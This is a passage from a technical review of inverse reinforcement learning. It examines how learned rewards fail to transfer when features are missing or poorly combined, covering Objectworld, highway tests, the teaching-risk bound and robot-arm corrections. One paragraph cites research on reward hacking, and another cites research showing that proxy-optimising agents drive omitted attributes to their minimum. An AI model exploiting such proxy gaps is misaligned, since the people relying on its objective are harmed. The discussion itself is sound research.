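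For example, suppose two reference states differ by 1 in a single feature and both have a reward of 1. Without the constant and the prior, the second term is 0.33 if the feature's relevance weight is 0.2 and −0.87 if it is 4, so the low weight scores higher. If the rewards are instead 1 and −1, the term is −9.65 with the low weight and −1.15 with the high one, so the high weight scores higher. A feature thus keeps a high relevance weight only if it separates states whose rewards have to differ.

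Levine and colleagues also subtract a penalty of Σ log(1 + λₖ), which pushes most relevance weights towards zero. This matters when two features coincide, as mud and darkness did for the walker. If the muddy reference states are exactly the dark ones, the kernel depends only on the sum of the two relevance weights. For a sum of 4, the penalty is log 5 ≈ 1.6 if one feature has all the weight and 2 log 3 ≈ 2.2 if they share it equally. MaxEnt attributed the low reward equally to mud and darkness, whereas GPIRL would attribute it to only one of them. Because the training data don't favour either feature, GPIRL is equally likely to choose mud, which gives a reward that transfers, or darkness, which gives one that sends the walker through the mud.

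To predict the reward of a new state, GPIRL computes kᵀK⁻¹u, where k lists the kernel values between the new state and the reference states. Suppose that at high speed the reward is −5 one car-length behind a police car and 1 at five car-lengths, and that the relevance weight for distance is 0.5. At two car-lengths the formula gives −3.8, a sensible interpolation. At twenty car-lengths both kernel values are practically zero, so the predicted reward is also practically zero. A state unlike anything in training therefore gets a neutral reward, however dangerous it is. The Gaussian process also provides a measure of uncertainty for such states. Levine and colleagues suggest using it to make the policy more cautious, but GPIRL does not use it.

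### Objectworld

Objectworld, which Choi and Kim later adapted, is an N by N grid with objects at random positions. Each object has an inner colour and an outer colour, drawn from C possible colours. The agent can step in any of the four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction.

The true reward has the same form as in Choi and Kim's version. It is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative where only the first condition holds, and zero elsewhere. Inner colours and all other outer colours are distractors.

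The learner receives the features in one of two forms. The continuous form has 2C numbers, each giving the distance to the nearest object with a particular inner or outer colour. The discrete form turns each distance into N binary features ("closer than 1", "closer than 2" and so on). On a 32 by 32 grid, this gives 128 binary features with two colours and 768 with twelve.

A weighted sum can match the true reward on one such grid and fail on the next. Suppose the positive reward is +1 and the negative one is −1, and a linear learner gives a weight of −1 to "within 3 of colour 1" and +2 to "within 2 of colour 2". The total is correct near both colours (+1), near colour 1 alone (−1) and near neither (0), but near colour 2 alone it is +2 when the true reward is 0. If every object of colour 2 in the training grid is right beside one of colour 1, no cell is near colour 2 alone, so the learned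 reward is correct in every cell. On a new grid with an isolated object of colour 2, the agent would go to that object and stay there, because the learned reward is higher there than in any cell where the true reward is positive.

Levine and colleagues gave each algorithm between 4 and 128 example paths of 8 steps, sampled from an expert that errs in the way MaxEnt assumes. They used the expected value difference to evaluate each learned reward on the grid where it was learned and on four others with new object positions (they mention ten on their conference poster), and repeated every test eight times. They compared FIRL, MaxEnt, and MaxEnt/Lp, a variant with a prior that drives the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They also ran several older methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, which consistently did worse.

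With 16 or more examples, GPIRL's rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, on both the training grids and the new ones. Sixteen examples amount to only 128 steps on a grid of 1,024 cells. GPIRL's performance held up as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more examples but always did worse than GPIRL. The prior in MaxEnt/Lp narrowed the gap but did not close it, which suggests that distractors caused part of MaxEnt's poor performance.

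FIRL failed differently because it assumes that every demonstrated action is optimal. When the expert made a mistake, FIRL built an elaborate reward under which that mistake was optimal.

### The police rule on new roads

On Objectworld, the weaker methods already performed poorly in training. The highway tests are more relevant to transfer because the training results there gave little indication of poor performance on new environments.

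The road is 64 car-lengths long and has the same lanes, speeds and slow traffic as Choi and Kim's version. The features are the agent's speed and lane, and the distance to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle in each lane, both ahead of and behind the agent. The expert follows the outlaw's rule, which here means driving no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle.

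Levine and colleagues supplied between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the training roads but much better on the new roads. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods had found a reasonable reward for the training road, but that "this reward was not expressed in terms of the correct features". With continuous features, the linear methods had difficulty even in training. The lawful driver's rule produced similar results.

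Levine and colleagues repeated the test with people driving the simulated car and trying to follow the police rule. A human driver's true reward is normally unknown, but here the researchers had prescribed the rule and could score against it. Although the drivers made mistakes, GPIRL recovered the rule more accurately than the other methods. Its learned reward penalises high speed only near police vehicles, while the rewards from MaxEnt/Lp and FIRL capture this relationship less clearly. The researchers chose these two methods and GPIRL for their video as the three best on the task.

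### Do the features explain the gap?

In the highway test, Levine and colleagues compared different learning algorithms. Every algorithm received the same raw features, including the agent's speed and the distance to the police, so none lacked a property that the rule depends on. The loss was small in training and large in transfer, which is the pattern one would expect if poor features were to blame. But "correct features" has to refer to what each algorithm built from the raw features, and the algorithms differ in other ways too.

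The comparison with FIRL is the hardest to interpret. GPIRL assumes the same model of an error-prone expert that generated the synthetic demonstrations, while FIRL wrongly assumes a flawless expert. That alone could explain why FIRL did worse. But Choi and Kim found that FIRL also did worse than GPIRL on both benchmarks when the expert was optimal, so the expert's errors are probably not the whole explanation.

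MaxEnt/Lp is a better comparison because it shares GPIRL's model of the expert and also suppresses distractors. The main remaining difference is that its reward must be a weighted sum of the listed features, so it lacks the composite "fast and near police". The transfer gap between MaxEnt/Lp and GPIRL is therefore decent evidence that a missing composite hurts performance on new roads. It isn't conclusive, because the two algorithms also suppress distractors differently, and a poorly tuned prior could leave some weight on features that happened to fit the training road.

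A linear reward may do well in training without the composite because a weighted sum of dozens of distance indicators can pick out particular stretches of the training road, much as a table of rewards would. "Seven lengths behind a motorcycle and three ahead of a civilian car" may describe exactly one place where the expert slowed down. On a new road, the same combination occurs somewhere else or nowhere. Levine and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for both the good training performance and the poor transfer.

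Two of the comparisons vary the features while holding the learner fixed. One changes the number of distractor colours. The other switches from discrete to continuous features, which made MaxEnt worse although both forms describe the same distances. A weighted sum can only raise or lower the reward in proportion to a raw distance, so it cannot express a threshold such as "within two car-lengths". This is clean evidence that the choice of features matters to a linear learner. However, the damage was already visible in training, so a designer would have noticed it before using the reward elsewhere.

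A cleaner experiment would keep MaxEnt and the demonstrations fixed and change only the list of features. One run would use the raw list, and another would add the composite "above double speed and within two lengths of police". If the missing composite explains the gap, adding it should improve the transfer score a lot and the training score only a little. A third run would remove the distractors without adding the composite, to separate the effects of the two faults. A fourth could test a proxy by replacing "police nearby" with "motorcycle nearby" on a training road where all the police ride motorcycles and nobody else does. Running GPIRL on the same four lists would show how much of its advantage remains once the linear learner has good features.

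Levine and colleagues predict the outcome of the second run when they write that MaxEnt should perform about as well as GPIRL if the designer already knows features whose weighted sum gives the reward. Choi and Kim's results support this indirectly. On Objectworld, their weighted sum of learned composites performed as well as GPIRL when the demonstrations were optimal, and better than GPIRL when the expert's policy included 20% random exploration. A linear reward is evidently no handicap on this benchmark once the right composites are available, but Choi and Kim also changed the learning algorithm, so their experiment is not the controlled test either.

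Levine and colleagues say they intentionally chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, so the size of the gap should not be read as typical. They add that a designer often can't be sure a linear set of features is good, which is fair, but neither benchmark measures how often that problem arises in real tasks.

The new environments also closely resemble the old ones, as the new stretch of highway did in the 2010 study. In Objectworld, only the objects move between environments, and their colours are random, so no distractor can act as a systematic proxy.

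### Deep networks and a task that defeats the Gaussian process

Objectworld became a standard benchmark for nonlinear IRL. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) used it to test DeepIRL, a version of MaxEnt in which a neural network computes the reward from the features. DeepIRL is trained in almost the same way as MaxEnt, except that an error signal is passed backwards through the network. This signal is the difference between the expert's visits to each state and the visits expected under the current reward, so training raises the reward of states that the expert visited more often than expected.

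On Objectworld, a network with two hidden layers matched GPIRL in training and transfer but needed more demonstrations to do so. Linear MaxEnt again failed to capture the reward. As the number of distractors grew, the network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL, which Wulfmeier and colleagues attributed to its spare capacity fitting the noise.

In Binaryworld, a newly devised second benchmark, each cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The feature list is complete and contains no distractors, yet GPIRL did markedly worse than DeepIRL on both the training grids and new ones.

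This happens because of the kernel. If each of the nine features has a relevance weight of 0.5, the rewards of a block with four blue cells and the same block with a fifth have a correlation of exp(−0.25), or 0.78, because the blocks differ in only one feature. Yet one reward is positive and the other negative. Two blocks with four blue cells each, all in different places, differ in eight features, so the correlation between their rewards is exp(−2), or 0.14, even though the rewards are equal. Adjusting the relevance weights doesn't help, because all nine features are equally relevant. After 128 demonstrations, GPIRL had learned the right reward for some of the blocks it had encountered, but its rewards for other blocks were inaccurate. To do well, it would need to encounter most of the 2⁹ = 512 possible blocks.

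Choi and Kim's method also did poorly on Binaryworld. A conjunction can describe one block, but "exactly four are blue" covers 126 blocks, and no short list of conjunctions captures them all.

Binaryworld suggests that GPIRL's transfer depends on more than finding the correct features. GPIRL assumes that states with similar relevant features have similar rewards. This was true on Objectworld but is false on Binaryworld, where GPIRL transfers badly even from a perfect list of raw features. A designer could fix this by adding one indicator for four blue cells and one for five, which would let even linear MaxEnt represent the reward exactly. Whether a feature is good therefore depends on how the learner generalises from one state to another.

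*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) stacks several Gaussian processes, so that the model first learns more abstract representations of the features and then learns a reward as a function of them.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also dropped the distance features. They gave a deeper network only the objects in each cell and let it learn the spatial features it needed from the surrounding cells. With enough extra demonstrations, its performance approached that of the network with the hand-made features. They note that it could not have done better, because the benchmark calculates the true reward from those same features.

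### Objectworld in 2026

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Objectworld with a reward that has only one parameter per feature and can still express some conjunctions. They learn a point θ in the space of features and make the reward fall with a state's distance from it, r = −½d². With ordinary straight-line distance, each feature contributes its own separate term to d², so the features cannot interact. Rusu and colleagues instead measure distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which

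d = arcosh(θ₀φ₀ − θ·φ), with φ₀ = √(1 + |φ|²) and θ₀ = √(1 + |θ|²).

Since φ₀ depends on all the features together, the effect of one feature now depends on the others. A simplified example with only the distances to colours 1 and 2, each set to 0 (near) or 10 (far), shows that this can be enough for Objectworld. The table gives the formula's rewards for θ = (0.88, 0.60), relative to a cell near neither colour. The weighted sum is the one from the example above.

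| Cell | True reward | Weighted sum | Hyperbolic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near both colours | +1 | +1 | +2.6 |
| Near colour 1 only | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Near colour 2 only | 0 | +2 | 0.0 |
| Near neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hyperbolic reward is too high for the good cells, but it ranks all four kinds of cell correctly and does not make an isolated object of colour 2 attractive.

Rusu and colleagues ran 16 repetitions on 32 by 32 grids with 50 objects, testing each learned reward on four new grids. The two hyperbolic versions had lower expected value differences than linear MaxEnt, the straight-line version and DeepIRL on both the training grids and the new ones. The more strongly curved version did best as the number of examples grew. The advantage was also larger on grids with more objects. Rusu and colleagues attribute this to hyperbolic space keeping the high-reward zones around neighbouring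 objects apart.

The comparison omits GPIRL, so it does not show whether the hyperbolic reward improves on the method introduced with the benchmark fifteen years earlier. DeepIRL is also a relatively weak baseline when demonstrations are scarce, since Wulfmeier and colleagues found that it needs extra ones. Each new grid had the same size and number of objects as its training grid. Because the results depended so much on crowding, a harder test would be to learn the reward on a sparse grid and use it on a dense one.

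## A learner who cannot perceive some of the features

In the highway and Objectworld tests, every learner received all the raw properties that the true reward depended on and only had to combine them correctly. A learner can also lack a relevant property, as the rocket's learner lacked acceleration. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) proved a bound on how much reward such a learner can lose when it imitates an expert. One of their motivating examples is a self-driving car that has only distance sensors and cameras but learns from a human driver, who judges the road in higher-level terms.

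### Policies that look the same to the learner

Haug and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum w\*·φ(s) of k features, scaled so that w\* has length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A deletes some features and keeps the rest. A can also combine features, as when a sensor counts passing vehicles without distinguishing cars from motorcycles and so reports the sum of two features.

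The learner matches Aμ, the expert's feature expectations μ as they appear through A. If the feature expectations of two policies differ by a vector v with Av = 0, the learner cannot tell the policies apart, no matter how many demonstrations it sees. These vectors form the kernel of A.

The paper's example is a corridor of five cells with rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and moves left or right at each step. The expert walks to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. Walking to the left-hand end and alternating there gives the same visible feature expectations, so the learner may do that instead and earn −0.75 per step.

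The expert's best behaviour is therefore not the safest demonstration. If the expert alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it earns only 0.25 per step, but the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner earns −0.25, so the worst case is much milder. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for learners with their own preferences or constraints. In its grid example, the learner will not spend much time near green objects, and the most rewarding object is in a place it avoids. The learner matches the expert's feature expectations as closely as it can and ends up with a poor policy, although a different demonstration would have led it to a better one.

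### The teaching risk and the bound

The teaching risk is the largest component of the true weights along any direction that the learner cannot see:

ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

It lies between 0 and 1. If A only deletes features, it equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the deleted features. In the corridor it is 1, because the only visible cell has zero reward.

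Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner matches the expert in what it sees, so that Aμ(expert) and Aμ(learner) are less than ε apart, then

|true value of expert − true value of learner| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · diam μ(Π).

- ε is the learner's matching error, measured in the features it sees.
- σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction perpendicular to its kernel. If a gauge shows a tenth of the true battery use, σ(A) is at most 0.1, and a small error in the reading can hide one ten times as large.
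- ρ(A; w\*) is the teaching risk.
- diam μ(Π) is the diameter of the set of achievable feature expectations, meaning the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies in the domain.

Let d = μ(expert) − μ(learner) be the difference in feature expectations. The proof splits d into an invisible part, which lies in the kernel of A, and a visible part perpendicular to it. A maps the invisible part to zero, so the mismatch the learner sees comes entirely from the visible part. This mismatch is below ε, and A multiplies the length of the visible part by at least σ(A), so the visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A). Since the weights have length 1, the visible part changes the value by less than ε/σ(A). The invisible part is at most as long as d, whose length is at most the diameter, and each unit of its length changes the value by at most ρ. Adding the two contributions gives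 the bound.

### A delivery robot that imitates perfectly and still loses reward

Suppose a delivery robot's true reward depends on three features: parcels delivered, with a weight of 2/3, units of battery charge used, with a weight of −1/3, and flowerbeds crossed, with a weight of −2/3. These weights have length 1. The robot perceives deliveries and charge but not flowerbeds, so

A = [1 0 0; 0 1 0],

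its kernel consists of the vectors (0, 0, t), and its teaching risk is 2/3.

There are six customers, and each delivery uses half a unit of charge. Three customers can be reached either by a path or across a flowerbed, and both routes use the same amount of charge. The robot may also skip customers. If we treat the totals as already discounted, the expert and the robot might behave as follows.

| | Deliveries | Charge | Flowerbeds | True value |
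|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 − 1 − 0 = 3 |
| Robot | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 |

The robot matches the expert in both features it sees but loses 2 of the expert's 3 units of value. The difference d is (0, 0, −3), so it lies entirely in the third feature, which the robot cannot see.

The theorem allows a larger loss than this. The two most distant policies are staying at home, (0, 0, 0), and making every delivery with all three crossings, (6, 3, 3). The distance between them, called the diameter, is √54 ≈ 7.3, so the bound is 2/3 × 7.3 ≈ 4.9. Most of that distance comes from deliveries and charge, which the robot has already matched. For exact matching, Haug and colleagues also give a tighter bound that replaces the diameter with the distance between the two policies being compared. Here that bound is 2/3 × 3 = 2, which equals the actual loss.

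Demonstrations do not always reveal a gap like this, even though an expert who avoids an invisible harm can appear to waste effort. The paper includes a proof that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except the reward that is zero everywhere. However, the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite domain with two or more features, that set has corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many different rewards. For example, the delivery expert's policy is also optimal for the visible reward with weights 2/3 and −1/3, where it ties with the flowerbed policy, so the robot cannot tell from the expert's behaviour that a feature is missing.

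A related theorem, which does not assume smoothness, shows that if the teaching risk is small, a policy that is optimal for the true reward is also nearly optimal for at least one reward the learner can express with the features it perceives. So if an expert looks far from optimal under every such reward, either the learner's features are missing something important or the expert isn't very good.

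### When a missing feature does no harm

If the learner exactly matches the demonstrations on the features it can perceive, its loss is at most the teaching risk times the distance between two policies it cannot tell apart. The loss is therefore zero if either factor is zero.

The teaching risk is zero when the true reward has no component in the kernel. A deleted feature meets this condition if it is only a distractor, with zero weight in the true reward. Blended features can meet it even with nonzero weights. The sensor that counts cars and motorcycles together does no harm if the driver's reward gives the two equal weight, because swapping one for the other leaves the reward unchanged.

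The distance is zero when policies that agree on the visible features must also agree on the invisible ones. A fence round the flowerbeds would ensure this, as would a layout in which every policy crosses the same number of them. An invisible feature may also be tied to a visible one, as mud was tied to darkness in the walker's training domain. Learner 1 had no feature for mud, and with the true weights scaled to length 1, its teaching risk was 5/√26, or about 0.98, which is almost the maximum. It still lost nothing in training, because matching the expert's darkness count there also meant matching the expert's mud count.

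*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) defines the representation error as the largest error, over all states, of the weighted sum of features that best approximates the true reward. Its guarantee allows for a loss of twice this error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.9, that loss is 20 times the error. The bound quantifies the graceful degradation that Abbeel and Ng described, and it holds even when the part of the reward that the features miss is non-linear. But it depends on the error in the worst state even if all policies visit that state equally often, in which case the error there doesn't affect how the policies compare.

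*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a weaker standard of harm in a related example, calling a proxy reward hackable if it ranks two options in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose that cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 each, and a robot's reward omits the kitchen. The robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but it never prefers a worse set of rooms to a better one. If its reward also omits the bedroom, it prefers cleaning the attic alone, worth 1, to cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. That preference matters only if the robot ever has to choose between those two options.

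### What the theorem implies for transfer

Haug and colleagues don't discuss transfer, so this is an inference from their theorem. The teaching risk and σ(A) depend only on the true weights and on what the learner can see, so they stay the same when the learner moves to a new domain, but the achievable feature expectations depend on the domain. A blind spot that barely reduced the learner's reward in training can therefore reduce it greatly in a domain where policies can differ more in what the learner cannot see.

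The theorem does not apply directly in the new domain, because the learner has no expert to match there. Splitting the reward into visible and invisible parts still bounds the loss if the learner has found the right weights for every feature it sees. The learner then chooses the policy that does best on the visible part, so the truly optimal policy cannot beat it on that part. Any loss must come from the invisible part, and it is at most ρ times the distance between the two policies in the new domain.

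For example, suppose the delivery robot learned in a garden where a fence protects the flowerbeds. Flowerbeds don't affect the expert's choices there, so the robot can learn the correct weights of 2/3 for deliveries and −1/3 for charge, and it behaves perfectly. It then moves to an estate with 20 customers and no fences, where crossing a flowerbed saves half a unit of charge per delivery.

| Route to one customer | Charge | Flowerbeds | True value | Robot's score |
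|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Across a flowerbed | 1/2 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

The robot crosses all 20 flowerbeds and earns about −3.3, whereas keeping to the paths would have earned it about 6.7. It therefore loses 10 here, though it lost nothing in the fenced garden, where its teaching risk was also 2/3.

This is worse in one respect than the earlier loss, where the two routes used the same charge and the indifferent robot might have taken the paths by luck. On the estate, crossing the flowerbeds earns it more reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) has a similar general theorem for agents that divide limited resources among several attributes. If the agent's proxy reward increases with some attributes and omits the others, and if optimisation settles on a final state, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*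 (2026) instead studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. It derives a geometric condition that the set of reachable states must satisfy for a fully catastrophic proxy of this type to exist.

The favourable case leaves out another source of loss. The fence kept the flowerbeds from affecting the expert's choices, so the robot learned its other weights correctly. Without the fence, the expert might have spent extra charge to avoid flowers, and the robot could have learned to reward using charge, much as Learner 2 learned to reward long walks. The visible part of the reward would then be wrong too, and the loss could exceed ρ times the distance.

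### Experiments on grids

Haug and colleagues tested the teaching risk on grids of 20 by 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks with one feature per block and random reward weights. They drew five random matrices A for each number of rows from 1 to 100. Each learner used an algorithm from Abbeel and Ng to match an optimal expert's feature expectations as seen through the learner's matrix. The researchers scored the resulting policy from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). They ran the test with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

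The learners' scores varied less as the teaching risk fell, as one would expect if the risk limits the possible loss. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, and the researchers describe the bound as overly conservative. For example, if all 100 weights have the same size, each is ±0.1, so two policies can differ in value by at most 0.2/(1 − γ). Their feature expectations can be up to about 1.4/(1 − γ) apart, and at that diameter the bound is tighter than this maximum difference only when the teaching risk is below about 0.14. A random matrix with ℓ rows leaves a risk of roughly √(1 − ℓ/100), so the learner would need about 98 of the 100 possible rows to reach that level.

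Learners with a high teaching risk did better when the discount factor was larger. According to the paper, heavy discounting makes it important to reach a good cell quickly, which requires knowing where the good cells are. With little discounting, finding any one of them eventually is enough.

These experiments do not show whether the learned rewards transfer to new environments, because each learner acted in the same grid as its expert. The random matrices also blend all the features, so they rarely hide one important feature completely while leaving the rest clear, as a missing sensor would.

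### Choosing which feature to reveal

If demonstrations cannot make up for a feature the learner fails to perceive, the remedy is to make that feature perceptible, for example by installing a sensor on a machine or pointing out a quantity that a human learner had overlooked. In TRGREEDY, an algorithm proposed by Haug and colleagues, the expert acts as a teacher and reveals one feature per round, choosing the one that most reduces the teaching risk. Each revealed feature adds a row to A, and the learner then trains a new policy. The process stops when the learner's true value is close enough to the teacher's or when the teacher has revealed the maximum number of features allowed.

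Suppose the delivery robot starts out seeing only deliveries. Its teaching risk is √(1/9 + 4/9), or about 0.75. Revealing charge would lower this to 0.67 and revealing flowerbeds would lower it to 0.33, so the teacher reveals flowerbeds first. The teacher would do the same in the fenced garden, where knowing about flowerbeds is useless, because the teaching risk does not depend on what policies can reach. Revealing flowerbeds first is inefficient if the robot will stay in the garden but sensible if it will later work on the estate.

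The researchers first tested TRGREEDY on grids of 25 blocks with a few very good blocks, a few very bad ones and the rest near zero. In most of the 100 runs, it first revealed one of the very good or very bad blocks. In another 100 runs on the 100-block grids, with 70 randomly generated features available to teach, TRGREEDY did significantly better than revealing features at random. It did slightly worse than a teacher that simulated the learner's next round for every available feature and picked the best. That teacher needs far more computing time and requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm, whereas TRGREEDY needs only the true weights and the kernel of A.

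Knowing the true weights is still a strong requirement. A teacher who could reveal any feature would reveal the reward itself, w\*·φ, and finish in one round. The method is therefore for cases where the teacher knows the reward but can convey only certain features, perhaps because sensors are expensive. A person who [teaches a robot a feature it lacks](#) rarely knows the weights as numbers.

Revealing an irrelevant feature never raises the teaching risk, because an extra row cannot enlarge the kernel. The measure therefore ignores the extra data a learner needs when it has irrelevant features. In a recent test, superfluous features had little effect. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes an agent that estimates another agent's reward by IRL in order to influence it. This agent's average return was −131.8 with two superfluous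 features and −130.9 with five, a difference within the spread of the three runs.

### Several partial views, and rewards that are not linear

*Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Singla and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to a learner that can watch the expert from several viewpoints, each with its own matrix. The same bound holds when A is the matrix formed by stacking these matrices vertically. If A has rank k, its kernel contains only the zero vector, so a learner that matches the expert exactly in every view earns as much reward as the expert.

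The experiments on choosing a viewpoint used 100 random grids of 10 by 10 cells with four types of object. Many of the views were near-duplicates, so a learner that chose at random often saw the same thing again. Three strategies for choosing complementary views did better than random choice for the first two-thirds of the demonstrations, and one stayed ahead to the end.

Klein and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails when the reward is not linear in the features. The learner's relative loss can then be unlimited, even if it matches the expert perfectly in every view and the views together contain all the information. Suppose that lifting a box takes both hands, and that one camera shows the left hand and another shows the right. The expert lifts with both hands in half of the demonstrations and rests in the other half. A learner could instead use exactly one hand each time, chosen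 by a coin toss. Each camera would record a hand in use half the time, as it does for the expert, but the learner would never lift the box. The missing composite feature is "left hand and right hand".

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose policy the learner cannot reproduce, but it assumes that the learner can represent the true reward, which rules out a missing reward feature. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) addresses transfer more directly. Its algorithm chooses both the environments and the feedback from which a learner infers the reward, and the learned rewards led to lower losses on held-out environments than uniform teaching did with the same budget. Teaching in several environments can narrow down the weights of the features a learner has, but it does not add a row to A, so a robot that cannot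 perceive flowerbeds has the same teaching risk however many gardens it is taught in.

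## A robot arm whose features omit what the person cares about

Haug and colleagues bound how much a learner can lose to a missing feature, but computing the bound requires the true weights, which a household robot does not have. People who work beside a robot can push it when they dislike what it is doing. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what a robot arm should learn from such a push when the arm's features omit the reason for it.

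In the group's standard scene, the arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf or a person's hand to a table, with a laptop in the way and a person nearby. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as the cup's height above the table. A person who dislikes the planned path takes hold of the arm and moves it.

### How a push changes the wrong weight

The usual method first bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, which gives a corrected path. It then updates the weights:

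new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. Like MaxEnt's gradient, this rule compares the features of what the person wants with those of what the robot would have done. It attributes every push to the features the robot already has.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height in metres, summed over ten points on the path, and its weight of −1 is correct. The person also wants the cup kept away from the laptop, but the robot has no feature for that. When the planned path crosses the laptop, the person pushes the cup around it, and the arm happens to rise by 5 cm at each of the ten points. The height total goes up by 0.5, so with α = 1 the weight changes from −1 to −0.5. The learned reward now penalizes height half as much, which the person never intended, and still doesn't penalize moving the cup near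 the laptop.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a person pushes the arm so that it holds a mug upright. The robot's only feature is distance from the table, so it learns spurious weights on distance and its path starts to oscillate. Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights would not solve the problem, because the robot would still favor whichever weights fit the push best, even if all of them fit badly.

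### Estimating whether any reward fits

Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate a second quantity, β, along with the weights. In their model, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(β × reward). MaxEnt fixes β at 1. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and at very high β the person almost always chooses the best path. If no weights make the person's path look good, a high β makes that path very improbable whatever the weights, and a β near zero fits best. A low estimate of β is thus a sign that the features omit something. The weights must have a fixed length for this to work, because doubling them and halving β gives the same predictions.

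The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm in four scenarios. For full demonstrations, the researchers compared 19 sets of feature weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, using 1,500 sample paths to represent what the person could have done instead.

| What the person tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
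|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high β for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, with the person in another position | No | Some demonstrations gave high β for "avoid the laptop", others low β for all weights |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, correct weights from all 12 together |

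The first two scenarios went as the researchers had hoped. In the third, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so distance from the laptop became a proxy feature, as darkness was for the walker, and the robot assigned high confidence to the wrong reward. Bobu and colleagues list this as a limitation but call the inference reasonable, since the robot can still do its original task using the other feature. That is true only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If someone moved the laptop, the robot would avoid its new position and could carry hot coffee straight past the person.

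The fourth scenario shows the opposite error. The feature adds up the distance from the table along the path, so the best path drops at once to just above the table and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them, and the robot treated this as noise. Low confidence can therefore mean that the robot has a poor model of how people move, even when no feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot tell these two causes apart.

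### Learning less from unexplained pushes

A push requires a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. The method compares the actual push u with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ reflects how much the person wants to save effort. In a simplified case, a robot that knows only about height receives a push of 3 units downwards and 4 sideways. A purely downward push of 3 would have had the same effect on height, so the difference is 25 − 9 = 16. If the person had pushed 3 units down and only half a unit sideways, the difference would have been 0.25 and the estimate 64 times as high. A lot of effort that has no effect on any known feature suggests that the person cares about something else.

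To calibrate the estimate, the researchers told 12 more people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The values of β were significantly higher when the robot had the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). The robot uses these data to calculate the probability that its features explain a new push, and it multiplies the weight update by that probability. If the probability were 0.1 in the laptop example, the weight on height would change from −1 to −0.95 instead of to −0.5.

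Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it learned. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The new method ended up closer to the desired path than the standard update did when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods did equally well when it was present.

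The participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot did the task the way they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

A missing feature also becomes harder to detect as the robot's set of possible rewards grows. A strange path is easy to notice when rewards are built from three features, but when they are represented by a neural network, some reward will explain almost any single path. Bobu and colleagues expect that only many varied demonstrations could rule out all the wrong rewards. The delivery expert's behaviour in the previous section was optimal for a reward without flowerbeds, so this method would have found nothing wrong there either.

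### Teaching the missing feature

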